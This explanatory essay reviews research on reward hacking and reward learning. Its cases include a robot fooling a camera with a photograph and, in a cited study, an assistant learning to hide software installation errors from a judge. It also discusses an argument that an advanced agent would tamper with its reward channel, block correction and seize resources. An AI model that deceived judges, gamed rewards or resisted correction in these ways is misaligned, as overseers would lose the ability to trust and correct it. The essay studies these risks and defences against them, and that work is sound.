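Adversarial training can also target the world model. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, study a planner that starts from random actions. It repeatedly calculates how a small change in each action would alter the predicted final state, then adjusts all the actions to bring that state closer to a goal state. The score is the distance between the two states, so there is no learned reward model to exploit.

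The planner still exploited errors in the world model. In a maze, the predicted distance to the goal fell steadily during planning, but the distance reached in the simulator did not. The cross-entropy method, the kind of repeated sampling that PlaNet uses, showed almost no gap between the two, but it is much slower because it has to run the world model on many candidate plans.

Agrawal and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy. They ran the planner's actions in the true simulator, added the resulting states to the training data and retrained the world model. This is close to what World-VLA-Loop does, but it did not improve the gradient-based planner. Their second method needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it changes the internal state z and the action a slightly, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the world model f to predict the recorded next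 state z′ anyway:

minimise the average of [ max over small δ_z and δ_a of ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ]

The size limits on the changes δ_z and δ_a depend on how much states and actions vary in the data. With this training, the gradient-based planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method on six simulated tasks and on a test of planning human body movements from first-person video, and it took about a tenth of the time.

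This is probably because the planner depends on how the predicted distance changes when a plan is altered slightly. An irregular world model creates many false dips, where the real result is poor but every small change to the actions increases the predicted distance. Retraining on the planner's own attempts can correct the prediction at one dip and leave the others. When Agrawal and colleagues plotted the predicted distance for a pushing task, adversarial training had made it smoother, while retraining on simulated attempts had made almost no difference.

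The perturbed examples have slightly wrong labels. If a recorded push moves a block 10 centimetres and the method changes it to a push that would move the block 11, the world model is still trained to predict 10. This error matters little where outcomes change gradually. But a gripper that is a centimetre out of place may miss the cup, and Liu and colleagues collected near misses so that their world model would learn such differences. Smoothing might undo some of that learning in tasks that depend on a precise grasp.

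### Does a stronger grader remove the incentive?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object that a better grader only makes exploitation harder. If some exploit still scores above honest work, a sufficiently thorough search will find it and training will reinforce it. The policy can also obtain any number of scores, while the grader's information about what people want comes from a limited supply of labels.

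Suppose honest answers score 0.8 and two exploits each score 0.95. If retraining lowers the first exploit's score to 0.3, it removes the incentive to use that exploit. Suppose retraining leaves the second exploit's score unchanged but reduces its frequency from one answer in a thousand to one in a million. The chance that the highest-scoring of 64 answers uses it then falls from 6 per cent to 0.006 per cent, but the highest-scoring of a million answers still uses it 63 per cent of the time. The second exploit is still rewarded, so retraining protects against it only when the search is small.

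The language results mostly fit the objection. Ensembles delayed the decline in quality but did not always prevent it, and Adv-RM made useful training two or three times longer. The adversary stopped finding exploits after two rounds, but this shows only that one kind of search could find no more. The theorems about hackable rewards imply that some exploits almost certainly remained.

The cube experiment addresses part of the objection, because the real attempts gave the grader information that neither model had. Adv-RM has no such source of new information, because its labels come from a second reward model. Li and colleagues' failure gate adds a rule that people wrote after watching failed videos. The rule also adds new information, but only about the kinds of failure those people had noticed.

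Developers may not need to remove every exploit. A grader is good enough for a given amount of search if the policy can find behaviour that does the task well more easily than behaviour that exploits the grader. Adv-RM met that standard for longer than its competitors, but it used three times as much compute and only slightly raised the best quality reached in the synthetic test. Both Adv-RM and World-VLA-Loop stopped after two rounds. To find out whether retrained graders remain good enough, researchers would have to run many more rounds, strengthen the policy's search each time, and check the highest-scoring behaviour using people or real outcomes.

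## When labels on adversarial inputs narrow the set of rewards

Retraining a reward model on an exploit lowers that exploit's score, but it may not narrow down which reward function is the true one. That depends on which reward functions fit the earlier labels and on what the person labeling the exploit can see.

### A camera above a table

A robot has to clear a dining table, and a camera above it records the result. The robot can do the task (T), fool the camera by holding a photograph of an empty table in front of the lens (F), or do nothing (N), which is worth 0. The developers consider four candidate rewards, each written as the value of T followed by the value of F. The table shows which answers from a judge are consistent with each candidate.

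| Reward (T, F) | Best outcome | "T beats N" | "F equals N" | "F equals T" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true reward | T | fits | fits | ruled out |
| (1, 1) | T or F | fits | ruled out | fits |
| (1, 2) | F | fits | ruled out | ruled out |
| (2, 0) | T | fits | fits | ruled out |

The first labels compare only a cleared table with an untouched one. People prefer the cleared table, and all four candidate rewards fit that preference. A planner that uses (1, 2) fools the camera, while one that uses (1, 1) takes whichever route is quicker. If clearing the table takes ten steps, holding up the photograph takes one, and γ is 0.9, then clearing is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and the photograph is worth 0.9, so the second planner fools the camera too.

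Suppose a search like ReQueST's finds the photograph trick, and a person who can see the whole room labels it no better than doing nothing. That label rules out (1, 1) and (1, 2). The remaining two rewards differ only in scale, so they lead to the same choices unless the task adds a reward of known size, like those Amin and colleagues used. Asking more people whether T beats N would not rule out any rewards.

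A judge who sees only the camera image gets the same picture for T and F, and so rates them equally good. This leaves (1, 1) as the only remaining reward. It looks to the developers as if they have fully identified the reward, but they have discarded the true one.

If a second judge then answers that F equals N, no candidate remains. An empty set is a useful warning that some label is wrong or the list of candidates is incomplete, but it does not show which. For example, a person who minds being tricked might hold the reward (1, −1), and their honest answer that F is worse than N would also empty this list.

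### What a label has to do

The example suggests that an input is worth labelling when two surviving rewards would give it different labels and the best behaviour under one has regret under the other. The photograph meets both conditions. Asking whether a cleared table is worth 1 or 2 does not, since both answers lead to the same behaviour here. Talvitie's picture of a ball on the rim also fails the test, because no real ball ever rests there.

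Exploits often pass the test, because the reward model scores them highly and some other reward that fits the data does not. Changing the environment, as in the slippery corridor, can distinguish the same rewards by making different behaviour optimal under each.

The label also has to reflect the true reward, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. Suppose a program assumes that each answer is right 90 per cent of the time and compares (1, 0) with (1, 1). Every answer that F equals N multiplies the odds in favour of (1, 0) by 9. If a careless judge gives nine right answers and one wrong one, the odds are still 9⁸, or about 43 million, to one in favour of the true reward. The judge who sees only the camera image gives the same wrong answer every time. After three answers the odds are 729 to one against the true reward, and more labels make the program more confident in the wrong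 one.

A label can mislead even when the judge sees everything, if the program interprets it using the wrong set of options. A person may approve the photograph trick because the only alternative was a broken plate. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that such mistakes can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

### Lower error and a smaller set

The feasible reward set and the reward model's error can change independently. The set depends only on the labels and the candidate rewards the developers allow, while the error is a property of one trained model.

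Suppose the reward model's prediction for a cleared table rises from 0.6 to 0.95 after more comparisons between cleared and untouched tables. Its error has fallen, but the same four rewards still fit the data. Suppose also that the model already predicted 0 for the photograph before anyone labelled it. A truthful label leaves that prediction unchanged but rules out two of the four rewards. The label is still useful because a second training run with a different random seed might have extrapolated differently and predicted 2 for the photograph.

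There may also be several ways to fool the camera. The robot could hold up a photograph, play an old recording, or push the dishes out of view. If each of ten tricks could independently be worthless or as good as clearing the table, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate rewards. A label on the photograph would leave 512, including one under which the other nine tricks are as good as clearing the table. If the developers instead assume that the reward depends either on the state of the table alone or on the camera image alone, the ten tricks are either all worthless or all as good as clearing the table. There are then two candidates, and one label is enough to rule out one of them.

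A trained network makes some assumption between these extremes, and nobody chooses it explicitly. After retraining, the network may have learned that dishes on the table are bad, or only that the white border of a photograph is bad, and its error on the photograph is zero in both cases.

The reward model's input must also include whatever the judge relied on. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) tested this with a simulated robot that feeds a person. The robot trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97.3 per cent of tests when the input included everything the preferences depended on, but in only 4.0 per cent when some of those features were left out. The average return fell from 126 to −121. With the incomplete input, the reward model could detect how close the spoon was to the mouth but not whether food spilled, and the robot brought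 the spoon close while spilling the food.

Robots trained on the true reward learned the task with the same restricted observations, so the missing information mainly damaged the reward model. Without the missing features, the model put too much weight on the relevant ones that remained. It also relied on one joint angle and two components of the robot's action that were unrelated to the true reward. Collecting more preferences about spilled food would not have given the model the missing features.

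### Low error and high regret

As in the wardrobe example, a reward model can have a very low average error and still lead to high regret. Suppose the developers have 10,000 labelled recordings, of which 5,000 show a cleared table, 4,990 show the robot doing nothing and 10 show the photograph trick. The model learns the first two groups perfectly but gives the photograph trick a reward of 2 instead of 0. Its average error is 10 × 2/10,000 = 0.002. The planner fools the camera every time, so it gets a true reward of 0 instead of the 1 it would get for clearing the table.

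The ten labels are enough to rule out (1, 2), but training did not fit them, much as DreamerV3's reward model failed to fit rare rewards.

A short calculation shows what would prevent this. Let ε be the average error on the labelled data. For each outcome, divide how often a policy produces it by how often it occurs in the data, and let C be the largest such ratio for either the best policy or the one the planner chooses. The average error along either policy is then at most Cε. The best policy's predicted return is therefore at most Cε too low, the chosen policy's is at most Cε too high, and the planner prefers the chosen policy. It follows that

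regret ≤ 2Cε.

In the example, the planner produces the trick every time, but the trick appears in only one of every thousand recordings, so C is 1,000 and the bound on regret is 4. If a quarter of the recordings showed the trick, a quarter showed the robot doing nothing and half showed a cleared table, C would be at most 4. An average error of 0.002 would then limit the regret to 0.016. Each outcome is worth either 1 or 0, so the planner would have to clear the table to keep its regret that low.

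Coverage in this sense means that the data contain enough examples of whatever the planner might choose and enough examples of good behaviour. It depends little on the number of labels. A million more recordings of cleared and untouched tables would lower the average error and raise C in proportion. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) examines this gap between error and regret.

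Labelling the planner's exploits improves coverage of its current behaviour. But the planner behaves differently with the retrained model, and its new behaviour may be as rare in the new data as the photograph was in the old. A developer can also bound C by keeping the policy close to the behaviour that produced the data. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play has this effect.

### Judges who see part of what happened

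In the camera example, the judge's wrong answers came from a limited view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when such answers are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method learns a reward model from people's comparisons of trajectories, then trains a policy against it. The judge sees observations of each trajectory, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the returns expected under that belief.

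In one of their examples, an assistant installs software on a user's computer. The judge reads only the log, and the assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −3, and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and success produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. An attempt is then worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 with errors left visible and 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 with errors suppressed.

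If the log mentions no attempt, the judge assigns probability p to the assistant having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it never having tried, so it rates the log at −3p. Suppressing errors appears to be worth 2 − 1.5p. This is more than 1 whenever p is below two thirds, so the assistant learns to hide its failures unless the judge is very suspicious.

In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than the truly best policy because it makes the judge overestimate its return by more. The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when a policy gives up real return to stop the judge from underestimating it. For example, if the judge distrusts a silent log, the assistant may print long reports that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when the state fully determines each observation, any trained policy that looks best but isn't must show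 at least one of the two failures relative to any truly best policy that looks worse. In simulations of the error-hiding example, the assistant began to hide errors exactly where the theory predicted.

Developers can take the judge's limited view into account. If they know what the judge believes after every observation, they can look for returns that would explain the comparisons, but more than one set of returns may fit. When the log shows a success, the judge cannot tell whether the assistant had suppressed errors. If both cases seem equally likely, the judge's comparisons depend only on the average of their values. The true values are both 4, but 14 for success with errors suppressed and −6 for open success have the same average and fit every comparison equally well. Under these values, suppressing errors is worth 0.5 × 14 − 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 and an open attempt is worth −4, so a planner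 would again hide its failures.

Let B be the matrix of the judge's beliefs, with one row for each observation sequence and one column for each state sequence. A change to the return function is invisible if multiplying it by B gives zero, because the judge's expected returns then stay the same. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons determine the return function up to an added constant and any invisible change that some reward function can produce. Unlike potential shaping, such a change can alter which policy is best. A reward that fits all the feedback perfectly can therefore lead to regret, which they show can in general be arbitrarily high.

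Four small simulations also tested modelling the judge's view in cases where the usual method had learned a suboptimal policy. This produced the optimal policy in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors because the feedback left the relevant rewards undetermined. One of the three successes was partly luck, since the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain there too.

### Combining doubtful views

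Labels can remove the ambiguity even if the judge cannot see the trick clearly. Suppose the judge of the dining table knows that robots sometimes hold up photographs, and gives this a 20 per cent probability whenever the picture shows an empty table. If T is the reward for a table that is really empty and F is the reward for a photograph of one, the judge rates the picture at 0.8T + 0.2F, which is 0.8 under the true reward. Developers who know about the 20 per cent no longer conclude that F equals T, but this rating alone still fits (T, F) = (1, 0), (0.8, 0.8), (0, 4) and every other pair on the same line.

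A second camera shows the table from the side, and the judge suspects a trick in that picture half the time. Its rating is 0.5T + 0.5F = 0.5. The two equations have only one solution, T = 1 and F = 0, although neither picture showed the judge what had happened.

Lang and Forré (2025) generalize this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that people judge a trajectory by a set of features, such as "the table is clear" or "the robot used a trick", and that each feature contributes to the return in proportion to its strength. A belief model specifies the actual strength of each feature in every trajectory and the strength the judge believes it has after every observation. The model is complete if every combination of feature strengths that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations the judge believes in after some observation. In that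 case, the judge's ratings determine the return function. In the table example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both weighted sums of the beliefs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5).

Lang and Forré were motivated by an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that a viewer believed the hand was holding the ball, they can attribute the approval to grasping rather than to hovering nearby.

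The method depends on accurate assumptions about the judge's beliefs. If the judge's suspicion of the first picture is really 22 per cent and the developers assume 20, the rating is 0.78 and the equations give T ≈ 0.97 and F ≈ 0.03, which is close enough. But if the second camera stood almost in the same place as the first, and the judge suspected a trick there 21 per cent of the time, the same mistake would give T = 0.58 and F = 1.58, and the planner would fool the camera. Lang and colleagues prove a similar bound. When no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred returns of at most a constant times its size, but that constant can be large if different returns lead to nearly the same feedback.

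Nobody has a list of the features a real person uses. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need an exact belief model if theirs can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. A linear translation from the developers' features to the person's is enough, if it is consistent with the person's beliefs. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained networks, but their results are entirely theoretical.

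### A number on a screen

The judges discussed so far could in principle have checked the situation in person. The hardest case is an agent that learns its goal only from the rewards it receives and can affect how they reach it. Suppose a screen shows a number that reports how good the state of the world is, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent could hypothesize that reward depends on how good the world is, or that it depends on the number on the screen. If the screen has always been accurate, both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received.

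Arbital's *Environmental goals* uses an apricot to illustrate the same difficulty. The designers want a real apricot on a plate and reward the agent when its sensors report one, but a capable agent may find other ways to produce the same sensor reading.

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) bases an argument for catastrophe on this ambiguity. A sufficiently capable agent will think of both hypotheses, and it can test them by making the number rise without improving the world. The test may be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the screen hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the agent normally receives 0.5 per step, and testing reduces this by 0.1 per step for ten steps. If the screen hypothesis is right, the agent can receive 1 per step from then on. With γ = 0.999, the agent loses about 1 by testing and could gain about 495, so the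 test is worthwhile if the agent gives the screen hypothesis a probability above about 0.2 per cent.

The result of the test is also predictable because the agent's reward is the number it receives, so changing the screen changes the reward. This rules out the hypothesis about the world and leaves the one about the screen. A long-term planner then has a reason to keep the number high, to stop anyone from correcting it, and to acquire more resources as long as any chance of correction remains. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. In their article for The Decoder, the researchers write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

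The argument needs six assumptions, and each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It might understand where reward comes from without pursuing it |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally | Designers could make it very pessimistic about untested actions, or keep it close to imitating people |
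| It has no strong initial bias towards the intended hypothesis | An agent that has only seen chessboards may never consider that a computer stores its score |
| Testing the hypotheses is possible and cheap | An agent that cares only about the near future may find every test too expensive |
| If no argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | Designers could seal the agent and its operator in a room until the task ends |
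| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one if winning is possible | Agents that advanced may never exist |

The calculation above shows how much the fourth assumption matters. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses about 0.65 by running the test and gains at most 1.7, so the test is worthwhile only if the agent gives the screen hypothesis a probability of more than 37 per cent.

### Does the agent pursue reward at all?

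The most contested question is whether agents trained with reward try to obtain it. Critics compare the agent to a monk who knows that a drug would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but also that taking it would change what he wants. He can understand this and still decline the drug. Most people likewise do not organise their lives around stimulating their brains' reward circuits.

Defenders reply with a harder task, in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence of what counts as success in each game, work out what produces reward, and then do that. An agent that has learned this strategy could apply it elsewhere. Its deeper motive makes no difference if it pursues reward whenever the strategy is useful. Defenders also argue that many human drives are innate, so people are a poor model for agents whose only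 source of goals is reward learning.

The video games show that some capable agents must model the source of their reward, but not that an agent will use the strategy where its existing habits already work. This is similar to the disagreement about diamonds and liemonds, and evidence about trained agents would be more useful than further analogies with people. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because some of the critics expect a capable agent to seize control of its reward button to stop training from changing its existing values.

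Others accept that an agent might interfere with its reward but doubt that the six assumptions are enough to lead to catastrophe. Catastrophe requires an agent that plans far ahead and always considers a slightly safer screen worth more effort. The ambiguity does not depend on any of the six assumptions, because it follows from how the agent receives its rewards.

### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

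Suppose the developers label adversarial inputs. They let the agent tamper with the screen, and when they see that the world is no better, they set the number the agent receives to 0 by hand. This contradicts the hypothesis that any tampering brings reward, but not the hypothesis that reward is whatever number the agent receives, because that number was 0. The agent can conclude that tampering fails when people catch it.

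Every label that comes through the channel fits the hypothesis "reward is what the channel delivers" by construction, so no label can count against that hypothesis. Accurate labels also fit the intended hypothesis and so don't distinguish between the two, while inaccurate labels count against the intended one.

Labels collected in advance are more useful for an agent that plans with a fixed reward model. A person can look at an imagined state in which the screen shows a high number and the table is covered in dishes, and give it a reward of 0. This label rules out a reward model that scores imagined states by the screen alone. Once training stops, the planner's scores come from the reward model, so changing the real screen or the stored labels does not raise them unless the model rewards those changes. This works only if the person can see both the screen and the table, and the reward model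 generalises to other kinds of tampering. The original ambiguity returns if the agent keeps learning from new labels and plans to influence them.

### Evidence from another channel

Another solution is to let the agent learn about a situation from somewhere else. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose observed rewards may be wrong in some states. Suppose an agent observes a reward of 0 in one room and 1 in a second, and the readings in at most one room are corrupt. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0 if the second room is corrupt, or both 1 if the first is.

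Now suppose the agent can learn about both rooms from either one, for example because people in each room describe the other. If both rooms report 0 for the first and 1 for the second, these must be the true rewards, because at least one room's reports are accurate. More generally, if at most q places give corrupt reports, 2q + 1 reports on a room from different places always determine its true reward, because most of them must be accurate.

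Without a limit on corruption, the paper's impossibility result also applies to these richer reports. For instance, an agent that learned its values from stories might find a state where the only stories it received were about its own greatness. Developers therefore need a reason to believe that the channels will not all fail together, which they lack if, for example, a hundred cameras are all connected to one computer.

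*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) separates the feedback from the action taken. At each step, the agent takes one action and asks for approval of another, drawn independently. Training reinforces only the action it asked about. Suppose honest approval is 1 for working and −1 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to any approval the agent receives. In ordinary training, tampering receives 9 and working receives 1, so the agent learns to tamper.

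Suppose an agent trained with decoupled approval tampers on a fraction p of its steps. Questions about working then receive an average answer of 1 + 10p, and questions about tampering receive −1 + 10p, so working averages 2 higher however often the agent tampers. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments with neural networks, agents trained this way avoided tampering and still did their tasks well, while standard algorithms led to tampering.

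The proof assumes that tampering affects all questions equally. If the agent can alter only the answers about tampering, those answers average −1 + 10p, where p is the fraction of steps on which it tampers, and the answers about working stay at 1. Tampering then scores higher than working when p is more than a fifth.

It can be hard to tell from a single case whether an agent tampered with the feedback or the feedback went wrong by accident. *REALab* (2020) avoids this problem by using simulated worlds where feedback passes through objects the agent can disturb. The experimenters know both the true feedback and the feedback the agent received, and they count an agent as tampering if it causes more corruption overall than baseline agents do. Developers can make that comparison only where they have a separate record of the true feedback.
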